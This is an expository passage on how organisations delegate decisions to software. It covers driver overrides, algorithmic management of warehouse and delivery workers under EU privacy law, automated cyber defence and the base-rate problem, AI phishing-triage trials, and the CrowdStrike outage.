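A driver's overrides can save time on average even if most of them are wrong. If a fraction *q* of the overrides are right and save *G* minutes each, while the others waste *L* minutes each, they save time on average when *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*. For example, if a good detour saves 12 minutes and a bad one wastes three, a driver who is right only one time in three saves an average of two minutes per override.

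Logistics suits this kind of trial and error because a bad detour affects one van for one afternoon, and a bad stock order usually affects one product for a few weeks. The company can record each override, compare the results and adjust either the software or the permission to override it. At Citigroup, however, a trader who dismissed a list of warnings started the sale of $1.4 billion of shares within minutes. A firm needs limits that the user cannot remove when one override can do that much harm.

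Overrides protect only against mistakes that people can see. A driver will notice a closed road, but she is much less likely to notice that a different order of stops would have saved her a second trip to the same neighbourhood. Avoiding such trips is one of the main ways ORION cuts costs. The merchants in the car-parts experiment had a similar difficulty with mature products, because the evidence against their judgement was in sales records that the software could analyse better than they could.

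Overrides are probably most useful when the software makes the same mistake everywhere. UPS can send a map correction to its whole American network within 15 seconds, and a wrong correction would presumably spread just as quickly. If it added a road that did not exist, thousands of drivers could ignore the road and still deliver most of their packages. But this works only if drivers can plan a route themselves. Bainbridge's warning about unused skills applies to them too, and many of those hired since 2016 may never have had to plan a route.

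## Software that manages warehouse and delivery workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, measure, reward or discipline workers. Warehouses and delivery apps do this through the scanners and phones workers already carry, which record almost everything they do. Although a UPS driver can ignore the route that software suggests, a worker cannot override software that measures her speed or closes her account. Much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from European data protection cases, because the authorities could inspect the software and demand documents.

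### From a scan to a warning letter

When a customer places an order, Amazon says, its software picks the nearest warehouse with the item in stock, works back from the promised delivery time and puts the order in a queue. In Amazon's French warehouses, employees get their next task from a handheld scanner and scan each item as they store, pick or pack it. *Employee monitoring* (2024), a summary by the French data protection authority, CNIL, of its case against Amazon France Logistique, reports that software uses these scans to measure each employee's errors, productivity and periods of inactivity.

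Supervisors see these figures on a dashboard that marks each idle period with a blue bar, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. They can also look up the time of every scan and an employee's hourly, daily or weekly totals. If an employee has too much idle time, or her performance falls by more than 10% from one week to the next, Amazon sends her an "awareness letter" to discuss whether she needs retraining, and disciplinary action can follow. In 2022, a senior Amazon manager told the British Parliament that staff could lose their jobs for missing targets, including an hourly rate and a limit on idle time, according to Lewis Silkin's *Amazon fined for excessive and illegal employee monitoring* (2024).

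Amazon uses software to decide what an employee does next. People apparently still decide whether to retrain or discipline the employee, but they rely heavily on the software's output. Amazon gave the CNIL three usual causes of a ten-minute gap between scans: a technical fault, an employee who has not mastered the task, and an unauthorised break. All three look the same on the dashboard, so a supervisor has to ask to find out which one occurred.

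### The French fine and the appeal

The CNIL inspected two of Amazon's warehouses in November 2019. Between them they had 2,714 permanent employees and more than 3,000 temporary ones. In December 2023 it fined the company €32 million, mainly over its monitoring of staff. Amazon appealed, and the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reached a different view of the three indicators at the centre of the case:

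| Indicator | What it flagged | CNIL, 2023 | Council of State, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | An item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one during storage | Unlawful, because it follows work to the second | Lawful, because it looks for mistakes and does not set a pace |
| Idle time | Ten minutes or more without a scan | Unlawful, because employees may have to justify any interruption | Lawful, because it ignores shorter pauses |
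| Latency | Gaps of one to ten minutes, around the start and end of shifts and breaks | Unlawful, for the same reason as idle time | Lawful, because it applies only at those moments |

The stow machine gun flagged people for working too fast. An employee who shelves two items within a second has probably not checked them properly or recorded the right location.

The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify the scanners and fairly precise monitoring. But it thought supervisors already had enough other live data to spot a problem, and that weekly statistics would show who needed training. It also objected that Amazon kept every detail about every employee for 31 days. The fine also covered lesser breaches, such as a video surveillance account that several people shared.

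Amazon called the findings factually incorrect and said such systems were standard in the industry. It argued that the stow machine gun encouraged safe posture and careful inspection, and that the idle-time indicator revealed faults in the flow of goods. It nevertheless promised to drop the stow machine gun and to raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. According to Wolters Kluwer, it also offered to keep the data for only seven days. Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024) reported that Amazon had filed its appeal by March 2024.

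On 23 December 2025 the Council of State cut the fine to €15 million. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026*, a digest of court rulings, the court found that the indicators did not intrude too far on employees' privacy or working conditions, but that keeping them all for 31 days was unlawful. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator for so long, and that the court described this as serious negligence.

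The court's reasoning is persuasive for each indicator separately, since each has a narrow scope. The CNIL was more concerned about their combined effect on a worker who knows that a supervisor may ask about any gap. Under the ruling, French employers may measure pauses by the minute if they have a good reason for keeping the details.

### How Foodinho scored its couriers

Foodinho runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined it €2.6 million over how it managed 19,000 couriers, according to PYMNTS's *Italian Data Protection Watchdog Fines Foodinho Over Gig Algorithms*. The company had failed to explain its algorithms well enough, ensure that their results were accurate or give couriers a way to challenge them, JD Supra reports. A Milan court calculated that the fine was 7.29% of Foodinho's annual worldwide turnover and annulled it as excessive.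 Italy's highest court then sent the case back for a new decision, holding that judges may also change the amount of such a fine, according to Portolano Cavallo's *Italian Supreme Court*.

A second investigation began after Sebastian Galassi, a courier, died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. An employee closed his account and chose "other" as the reason, because the software's list did not include death. The system then automatically sent Galassi a message about the closure. Foodinho said the message was a mistake, since Galassi had broken no rule.

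Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority's decision in the second case, explains how Foodinho calculated an "excellence score" for each courier. The score combined four measures, each from 0 to 5, with different weights in each city. Here are the weights for Florence, with two invented couriers:

| Measure | Weight | Courier A | Courier B |
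|---|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 45% | 4 | 4 |
| Turning up for booked shifts | 5% | 5 | 0 |
| Customer ratings | 33% | 4 | 4 |
| Work at times of high demand | 17% | 0 | 5 |
| Score | | 3.37 | 3.97 |

Courier B has the worst record in the city for missing shifts but still ranks higher, because he works at dinner time on Saturdays and Sundays. Courier A might be a parent who can't. (The real score also gave more weight to recent work.)

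Foodinho then stretched the scores within each city to run from 0 to 5. If the lowest courier had 4 and the highest had 5, these became 0 and 5, and a courier with 4.2 ended up with 1. Small differences between good couriers became large ones, and a courier's score could fall because others had improved.

Couriers booked shifts at 4 p.m. on Mondays and Thursdays, and those with high scores chose first. In Rome and Milan some shifts filled up every day, so couriers with low scores missed them. Missing them could keep a courier's score low, because quiet shifts bring fewer orders and the number of orders delivered was the largest part of the score. But the score covered the last 28 days on which a courier had used the app, so days without a shift did not lower it.

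Foodinho argued that its staff could intervene, and submitted an expert's report that found 198 manual changes to scores and shifts in a week across Italy. The authority considered this far too few for a company with thousands of couriers. The changes also came after the software had set the scores. The authority concluded that software alone decided which couriers got which shifts and orders. The app assigned orders using the courier's vehicle, location and phone battery, and the distances to the restaurant and the customer. A labour court in Turin had already reached the same view of the score in March 2024.

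### When a person only confirms the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions significantly affect them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person contest the decision and have a human review it. Companies can avoid these duties by showing that a human took part in the decision, so several cases have depended on how much that human did.

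Foodinho could block a courier's account temporarily or deactivate it, usually permanently. In 2022 it blocked accounts 53,861 times and deactivated 6,369. About 36,500 couriers worked for it that year, so each was blocked about one and a half times on average. Software imposed the blocks automatically, for example when a document expired or a courier was holding too much of the customers' cash, and staff lifted them after checking that the courier had fixed the problem. Before deactivating an account, Foodinho suspended it and gave the courier six days to respond to an accusation such as fraud.

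Foodinho said its staff checked the data manually before deactivating anyone, but it gave the authority no evidence that the check made a difference. In some cases there was little to check, such as when a courier booked two shifts on different days within a second and the company assumed, probably rightly, that he was using a bot. The expert's report on deactivations covered only records that carried an operator's email address, so it could not have included an account that the software had closed by itself.

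The company, whose Spanish parent owned the system, did not fully understand it either. During the inspection, it discovered that the software was giving every Italian courier a fixed rating of 4.5, left over from a way of working that Glovo did not use in Italy. The authority fined Foodinho €5 million, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Business and human rights* reports that, among other breaches, the app tracked couriers' locations even when it was closed, until August 2023.

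Uber also argued that people had reviewed its decisions when four drivers, three from Britain and one from Portugal, took it to court in Amsterdam. It had notified them, without any personal contact, that their accounts were closed for fraud, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The drivers asked for the data and reasoning behind the decisions. The lower court accepted in 2021 that people had been involved. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding and said the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister in the case.

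The appeal court ruled the same day in two related cases, one against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Across the three rulings, the decisions it treated as automated included assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating the probability of fraud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the companies could not cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand a decision. Uber was still not complying in October 2023, when a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. The cases were about the right to an explanation, so they did not establish whether the drivers had committed fraud.

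Under guidance from European data protection authorities, which the Italian decision quotes, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change an automated decision and should consider all the relevant data. A simple test would be to count how often reviewers reverse what the software proposed. If they confirmed all of 6,000 proposed deactivations, either the software made no mistakes or the reviewers weren't really checking for them.

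Adding a person at the last step may not stop a decision from counting as automated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it decisively. The case concerned a probability calculated from someone's personal data, but a manager who dismisses the lowest-scoring worker would be in a similar position.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

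Under the GDPR, Uber drivers had to sue to find out why they had lost their work. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires companies to explain much more in advance. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers digital labour platforms, which organise paid work requested by customers through an app or website and automatically monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees. An ordinary warehouse is not a platform, so the directive would not have applied to Amazon's French case.

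| Subject | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell workers what it monitors, which decisions software makes or supports, the main factors and their relative importance, and the grounds for closing an account |
| Restricting, suspending or closing an account | Have a person make the decision, and give the worker written reasons |
| Other decisions by software, such as assigning work | Explain a decision if the worker asks, and reply within two weeks if she requests a review |
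| Oversight | Evaluate the effects on workers at least every two years, using staff who are trained and have the authority to override the software |
| Forbidden data | Not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while they are neither working nor offering to work |

The directive also treats a worker as an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls her, unless the platform proves otherwise.

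Foodinho's automatic blocks would probably break the rule on suspending accounts, even when the reason is as simple as an expired document. Having a person decide each one would not be very expensive, since 53,861 blocks a year at five minutes each come to about 12 hours of work a day for the whole country. But reviewers with only ten seconds per case would do little more than confirm the software's decision. The requirement that reviewers have training and authority is meant to prevent this, but it will be hard to enforce unless inspectors can see how long each decision took and how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

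### Quota laws in American warehouses

American states have mostly regulated the targets that software enforces. California's law on warehouse quotas, which took effect in 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of any quota and of what could happen if she misses it. A quota may not prevent her from taking breaks or using the toilet, and she can ask for records of her own work speed. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

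In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon disputed the fine and said it had no fixed quotas because it compared employees with their peers. This is a weak defence if the company disciplines the slowest workers, because those workers then have a quota in practice. Comparison with peers can be harder on workers than a fixed number, because the standard rises whenever colleagues speed up and workers can't know at the start of a shift how much work will be enough. Foodinho's couriers had the same problem with a score that depended on every other courier in the city.

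The quota laws still let employers use software to measure and rank their staff. The laws' main benefit is that a worker who knows her target can dispute it, or show that meeting it would have required her to skip a break.

### Whether the software causes injuries

In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published a report on injuries in Amazon's warehouses. They calculated that Amazon's injury rate in 2023 was more than 30% above the average for American warehousing, and that over seven years its workers had been nearly twice as likely to get hurt as those at other companies. The first gap is smaller, probably because Amazon employs so many warehouse workers that its own injuries raise the average.

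The comparison shows that Amazon's warehouses record more injuries, but not that software or speed is the reason. Suppose 8 in 100 workers get hurt each year in warehouses that handle heavy goods and 4 in 100 in warehouses that handle light goods, whatever the pace. A company that mostly handles heavy goods would then have a high injury rate even if its software had no effect. Employers also differ in how carefully they record minor injuries.

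The Senate report describes better evidence from a study inside Amazon. Early in the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining people who worked too slowly and gave staff more time off. An internal team, Project Soteria, linked both changes to fewer injuries and recommended keeping them, but the company's leaders refused. Amazon replied that a second team had examined the analysis and found it invalid. The company also said that the Senate report relied on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes, and that Amazon's recorded US injury rate had fallen by 28% between 2019 and 2023.

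Project Soteria avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies, because the buildings and the kind of work stayed largely the same. But the pandemic also changed what customers ordered and how many people worked each shift, which could have affected injuries. Amazon's reply is hard to assess without seeing what the second team found wrong. The fall in the company's injury rate doesn't show whether fast work is dangerous, since new equipment or better training could reduce injuries even if it were.

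Showing that the software harmed workers would require evidence that it made them work faster and that the faster pace injured them. Project Soteria's evidence is mainly about the link between pace and injury. Foremen enforced quotas with stopwatches long before scanners, so some of the pressure would exist without software. Scanners probably add to it because they record pauses that a foreman would miss. But software can also slow people down, as Amazon said the "stow machine gun" indicator was supposed to do in France.

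A randomised trial could show whether warnings about speed and idle time affect injury rates. Amazon could switch off the warnings in randomly chosen warehouses and compare injuries after a year, much as it randomly assigned products to test its purchasing software. If 6 in 100 workers normally get hurt each year, reliably detecting a 10% reduction would take roughly 25,000 workers in each group, and more if injury rates vary a lot between warehouses. Few employers other than Amazon have enough warehouse staff to run such a trial.

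## Automatic blocking and containment of cyberattacks

Foodinho gave a courier six days to respond before it closed his account for fraud. A company cannot wait that long while an intruder is encrypting its files. Its security software may disable an employee's account or disconnect her laptop from the network within seconds, and staff find out afterwards whether she did anything wrong.

### From warnings to actions

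A spam filter scores each incoming message and moves likely spam to a junk folder or to quarantine, a separate store from which someone can retrieve it. Human approval would be fast enough, since an email can wait a few minutes, but the approver would have to look at every spam message, which is the work the filter is meant to save.

Speed mattered more with antivirus software, because a malicious program can start doing damage as soon as someone opens it, and that person often can't easily tell whether it is safe. The software therefore checks the file first and moves a suspicious one to quarantine, where it cannot run. Staff can restore the file, so quarantining a safe one by mistake usually does little harm.

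Research on detecting intruders automatically began around 1980. Early systems read a computer's activity records and warned a security officer, who decided what to do. An intrusion prevention system applies similar tests to network traffic as it passes through and blocks whatever fails them. It has only a fraction of a second for each decision, so nobody can approve a block beforehand. Its mistakes also do more harm than false warnings, which waste an analyst's time, because blocking legitimate traffic can turn away a customer.

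Automatic containment goes further. When an intruder already seems to be inside, security software isolates a device or disables an account without waiting for human approval. Microsoft introduced its version, automatic attack disruption, in 2022, according to Packt's *Microsoft Defender XDR’s automatic attack disruption*. Intruders used to explore a network slowly by hand, which gave defenders time to respond. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), the incident responder Matt Bromiley describes an attacker who went from exploring a network to moving between its machines within minutes.

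Investigating one alert takes about 75 minutes on average, according to a survey for Prophet Security, which sells AI for this work (IT-Online, *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, 2026). Nearly three-quarters of the organisations surveyed received more than 50 alerts a day. At 75 minutes each, 50 alerts would keep almost eight analysts busy for a full working day.

### How Cloudflare drops a flood

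Traffic to a website that Cloudflare protects goes first to one of the company's data centres, which are in more than 330 cities. Software there samples the passing packets and looks for features shared by the packets in a sudden surge. It then writes a rule that matches those features, and the servers discard every packet that fits the rule until the surge ends.

Suppose an online shop normally receives 2,000 packets a second, of many sizes. Suddenly 900,000 a second arrive, nearly all 512 bytes long and addressed to a port (a numbered entry point on a server) that the shop never uses. A rule that drops 512-byte packets to that port blocks the flood without affecting customers. If the attacker instead imitates people loading the shop's home page, the rule has to use subtler features and will probably block some real customers too.

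Cloudflare says no person had to intervene in any of the 18.2 million network-layer attacks it stopped in the third quarter of 2026. Of these, 96% ended in under ten minutes and 98% stayed below one gigabit per second, which is small by current standards but enough to overwhelm a typical server. Some record-breaking attacks lasted only 35 seconds, and Cloudflare (2026) argues that even ten minutes is too little time for a person to respond in practice. This is a slight exaggeration for a single attack, since an analyst on duty might react within five minutes, but the target would be offline until then.

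Comparing the company's figures across years requires care. Cloudflare (2025) reported 8.3 million attacks for the third quarter of 2025, suggesting that the number slightly more than doubled. However, Cloudflare reported 208% growth in network-layer attacks, which implies only about 5.9 million a year earlier. The 8.3 million presumably included other kinds of attack. Cloudflare also sells the protection, and its quarterly totals include blocked attacks but not genuine visitors blocked by its rules.

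Those visitors probably lose little. When a rule drops a genuine packet, the sender's computer often resends it, and the rule disappears once the flood is over. Without filtering, the flood might have kept the same visitors out anyway.

### Why most alarms are false

A flood of traffic stands out because of its size. An intruder with a stolen password is much harder to spot because he does many of the same things as the employee it belongs to, and because intrusions are very rare compared with ordinary activity.

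Suppose a company's computers record 10 million events, of which 100 are attacks. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. It raises 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. This is the base-rate problem. If *r* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events it flags, the probability that an alarm is real is

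*rd*/(*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Because *r* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*:

| Harmless events flagged | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

Catching every attack instead of 99% would add a single correct alarm to each row.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to computer security. Stefan Axelsson imagined a small office with a million activity records and two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. In the published tests he reviewed, some detectors that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close to this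 standard. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour, which have a better chance of noticing a new kind of attack, raised far too many false alarms.

Nobody had tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so Axelsson turned to research on power stations and factories. That research suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois logged 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, and had 227 reports of true attacks for the period from 2002 to 2022 (Yang, 2024). Even if all 227 attacks had happened between 2018 and 2022, there would have been about 500,000 alerts for each one. A single attack can set off many alerts, so this ratio does not give the share of alerts that were false.

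### How analysts experience false alarms

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor companies' networks for attacks. The title comes from one analyst's estimate, rather than a measurement, that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The interviewees worked mostly in Britain, at organisations where the researchers already had contacts.

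In most of these alarms, the software had correctly found what it was looking for, but the activity had an innocent explanation. The analysts called these "benign triggers" and distinguished them from false alarms, which are raised when nothing relevant to security has happened. One tool flagged every computer with an outdated version of Java, which many companies knowingly keep. Another raised an alarm whenever a retailer sold a "drop table", apparently a folding side table, because attackers use the same words as a command to delete data. The analysts could not turn that rule off without missing real attacks. If the software had blocked the suspicious requests instead of reporting them, the retailer might have been unable to sell the table online.

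A more accurate detector would still raise benign triggers, which are alerts about real but legitimate activity, because it would lack information about the business. For example, one team investigated heavy traffic between a customer and another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company.

A long run of false alarms makes people less likely to act on a real one. In 2013 attackers installed software on the network of Target, an American retailer, to steal customers' card data. A new detection tool flagged it, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say that switching it off is common, because most security operations centers don't trust their detectors enough to let them interrupt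 the business. This caution is reasonable at ordinary false alarm rates, but it works only if people respond to the alarms.

Security teams often can't investigate every alert. In the Prophet survey, organisations left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 40% had disabled detection rules, or considered doing so, because they lacked the staff to follow up. Leaving an alert uninvestigated has the same effect as deciding to let the activity continue.

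### How Microsoft isolates a device

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption deals with the base-rate problem by combining signals before it acts. The security blogger Appel explains that it merges related events from devices, user accounts, email and collaboration tools into a single incident. For example, an employee might open an unusual attachment, her account might then log in from a country she has never visited, and her laptop might start trying passwords on a server. Any one of these events could be innocent, but together they usually indicate an attack.

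Combining signals can make it much easier to tell attacks from harmless events. Suppose one event in 100,000 is part of an attack, and each signal independently appears in 99% of attack events but only 0.1% of harmless ones. An event with one signal has about a 1% chance of being part of an attack. With two signals the chance is 91%, and with three it is 99.99%.

This calculation assumes that harmless signals occur independently, but they often don't. An engineer doing emergency repairs from a hotel abroad might set off all three at once. Requiring more signals also gives the attacker more time and misses attacks that produce only some of them. If each signal appears independently in 70% of attacks, software that requires all three will catch about a third of attacks.

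Once its confidence in a detection is high enough, the software can suspend a user's account, block all communication with a suspicious device, or isolate a device. Isolation cuts most of the device's network traffic but keeps it connected to the security services that staff need to investigate. Microsoft says isolation requires a verdict with 99% precision, meaning that about 99 out of 100 isolated devices are under attack. This is a much stricter standard than catching 99% of attacks. In the example with 10 million events, a detector with 99% precision that caught 99 attacks could raise only one false alarm. The 99% figure is Microsoft's own, and precision does not measure how many attacks the software misses.

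Whether 99% is the right threshold depends on the device. By the rule that banks can use for card payments, a company should isolate a device when the probability of an attack exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *C* is the cost of a wrongful isolation and *L* is the extra damage an attacker does while staff decide. If that damage is $20,000 and wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, the threshold should be about 1%. For a computer that runs a production line, where a wrongful isolation costs $180,000, it should be 90%. Microsoft's threshold is much more cautious than most laptops seem to need. However, Microsoft cannot know every customer's costs, and a customer who suffers a few wrongful isolations may switch the function off, as Target did with its own tool.

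Customers can exclude devices or accounts in advance, but only a security administrator or someone more senior may do this. Microsoft advises against it because exclusions make the protection less effective. Excluding a few machines that a company cannot do without, even briefly, is still sensible. For everything else, isolation expires after a limited time, and staff can end it sooner. An "Action center" lists what the software and the staff have done and has an "Undo" option for contained users and devices. Staff can also re-enable an account there after their investigation.

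### A mistake that "undo" could not fix

In January 2023 a faulty update to Microsoft Defender caused one of its rules to match harmless files. The rule was meant to stop malicious macros, small programs inside Office documents, from using certain Windows functions. On affected computers it deleted shortcuts from the Start menu, the taskbar and the desktop. The applications were still installed, but employees could no longer open them in the usual way.

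Microsoft corrected the rule in a later update. Until then, administrators could set it to report matches without acting on them. Neither step restored the shortcuts, so Microsoft published a script that recreated them for many common programs, and companies had to replace the rest themselves. Quarantining the shortcuts would have made recovery easier because quarantine keeps the original file.

The mistake also occurred on many computers at once. A small support team can deal with scattered errors, such as isolated laptops being cut off, but a bad update produces the same error everywhere on the same morning. An average such as 99% precision can make errors seem scattered even when they occur together. A bad update can also do much worse than delete shortcuts, as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 showed.

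### AI agents that sort alerts

Several companies now sell AI agents that investigate alerts and decide which ones a person should see. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), James Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested the company's agent for phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. He asked 167 professional analysts to classify 25 emails each, all of which Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious.

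Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups. The first worked without the agent. The second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had labelled malicious at the front of the queue. The third got the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had chosen it. The agent had made no errors on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted errors by attaching false verdicts with plausible explanations. Each analyst received one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious.

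Analysts assisted by an error-free agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as unassisted analysts. When the agent made mistakes and the queue contained more malicious emails, they still found about three times as many. Around 80% of the gain came from removing emails that the agent classified as harmless, which the commercial product closes without showing them to anyone. Most of the improvement therefore comes from delegating decisions to the agent, and much less from giving analysts better advice.

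Analysts did not simply accept the agent's warnings. When it wrongly called an email malicious, they agreed about as often as analysts who had not seen its verdict. They were much less careful when it called an email harmless:

| Planted error | Wrong answers with the agent's verdict | Wrong answers without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless email labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious email labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |

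Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent has cleared, because they will mostly agree with it. But the result also supports hiding the verdict from them. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent misses 24. If nobody checks the emails it cleared, all 24 get through. Analysts checking them would catch about 13 if they saw the agent's verdicts and about 20 if they didn't. Checking every cleared email would use up most of the time the agent saves, but a company could have analysts review a random sample without the verdicts to learn how often the agent is wrong. The percentages behind these figures are rough, because the collection contained only 11 malicious emails.

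The usefulness of an automated investigator depends heavily on what share of its alerts are real attacks. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), where about 60% of the test cases were real, an agent that investigates security incidents caught 97.1% of real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. At those rates, if it received the 99 real and 10,000 false alarms from the earlier example, it would send analysts 96 real alarms and 2,660 false ones. This would cut their work by almost three-quarters, but only 3.5% of the alarms they received would be real. If the agent instead disabled an account for each of these alarms, nearly all of the accounts would belong to innocent people.

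Practitioners are increasingly worried about the attacks that such agents dismiss. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The staff valued language models for routine work such as writing reports, but most rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. As they delegated more, their concern shifted from false alarms to attacks that people would miss by relying too much on the model. The planted errors in Bono's trial suggest this concern is justified. In the survey of 536 practitioners that Help Net Security reports, two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than 20 times.

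### How many teams let software act alone

In five surveys from 2024 to 2026, between 13% and 32% of security teams let software respond without approval. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, ran two of them. SANS (2024) published the first, and the security company OPSWAT summarises the second, probably the 2025 edition. Security companies ran or commissioned the other three, which appear in Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*.

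| Survey | Share | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS, 2024 | 16% | Teams with fully automated response | SANS |
| SANS, probably 2025 | 13% | Teams with fully automated response | OPSWAT |
| Darktrace, 2026 | 14% | Security professionals who let AI take some corrective actions alone | Darktrace |
| Kai, 2026 | 32% | Organisations that let software fix security flaws without approval | Campus Technology |
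| Strike48, late 2026 | 30% | Teams that give AI agents high or full autonomy | Infosecurity Magazine |

The figures come from different questions and respondents, so they do not show a trend. Kai's figure is about repairing flaws rather than containing attacks. In the Strike48 survey, another 23% of teams let agents act within defined boundaries, so the share that delegates some decisions could be as high as 53%.

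All of these surveys probably understate how much companies delegate to software. A manager who says that software may not act alone in her security operations center almost certainly has a spam filter and antivirus software, and may pay a company like Cloudflare to block floods of malicious traffic. She no longer thinks of what these tools do as making decisions. As in finance, the low figures mostly reflect caution about the newest software.

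Some of that caution is about explanations. In Darktrace's survey, 74% said they were limiting what AI could do in their SOC until its explanations improved. Human analysts may also struggle to explain their decisions. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* describes a field study in which 12 employees of one SOC judged real alarms correctly 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct justification.

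Strike48's respondents most often wanted proof that an agent had been accurate in their own environment over time (57%), and 40% wanted a reliable way to undo its actions. It is hard to prove that an agent rarely misses attacks. A company with two serious intrusions a year would need ten years to collect 20 cases, and by then it would probably have replaced the agent several times.

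## CrowdStrike and Cloudflare: outages caused by defensive software

Many companies let their security software update itself at any hour without approval, even though they would never let software disable an employee's account. Attackers keep changing their methods, so suppliers send out new detection rules as soon as they have them, and each machine installs them immediately. On 19 July 2024, one such update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. In late 2025, two faulty changes at Cloudflare spread through its whole network and cut off many of the websites it protects.

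### A list one item too short

CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. Its trained models come with the program. Between releases, CrowdStrike also sends out small data files containing patterns, written by its engineers, that describe how attackers behave. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file that caused the crash contained such patterns and had nothing to do with the company's AI models.

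The patterns described suspicious uses of named pipes, channels that programs on the same computer use to pass data to each other. When a program created a pipe, Falcon collected facts about the event and compared them with the patterns. CrowdStrike had defined each pattern with 21 fields, but the code that collected the facts supplied only 20.

The mismatch did no harm for about five months because every pattern CrowdStrike had sent out accepted anything in the 21st field, as did the patterns in its tests. Falcon therefore never had to look up the missing value. For example, suppose a pattern has fields for the pipe's name, the program and the user, but Falcon supplies only the first two. If the pattern accepts any user, Falcon doesn't need to look up the third.

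On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A checking program approved them because they matched the definition, which also had 21 fields, but it did not run them in Falcon. When Falcon looked for the 21st item in a list of 20, it read whatever came next in the computer's memory and treated that as the address of the missing value, but the address was invalid.

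An ordinary program that uses an invalid memory address usually just closes. But this part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls the whole machine. Windows shuts down when kernel code makes this mistake, because carrying on could damage data. Falcon also loads early when a computer starts, to catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs. A crashed computer would therefore restart, load the same file and crash again.

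### Repairing the machines by hand

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that were switched off during that time were not affected. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026).

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Some recovered after several restarts because they downloaded the correction before crashing again. For most of the others, somebody had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file, often after typing a long key to unlock an encrypted disk. Spending 15 minutes on each of 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours.

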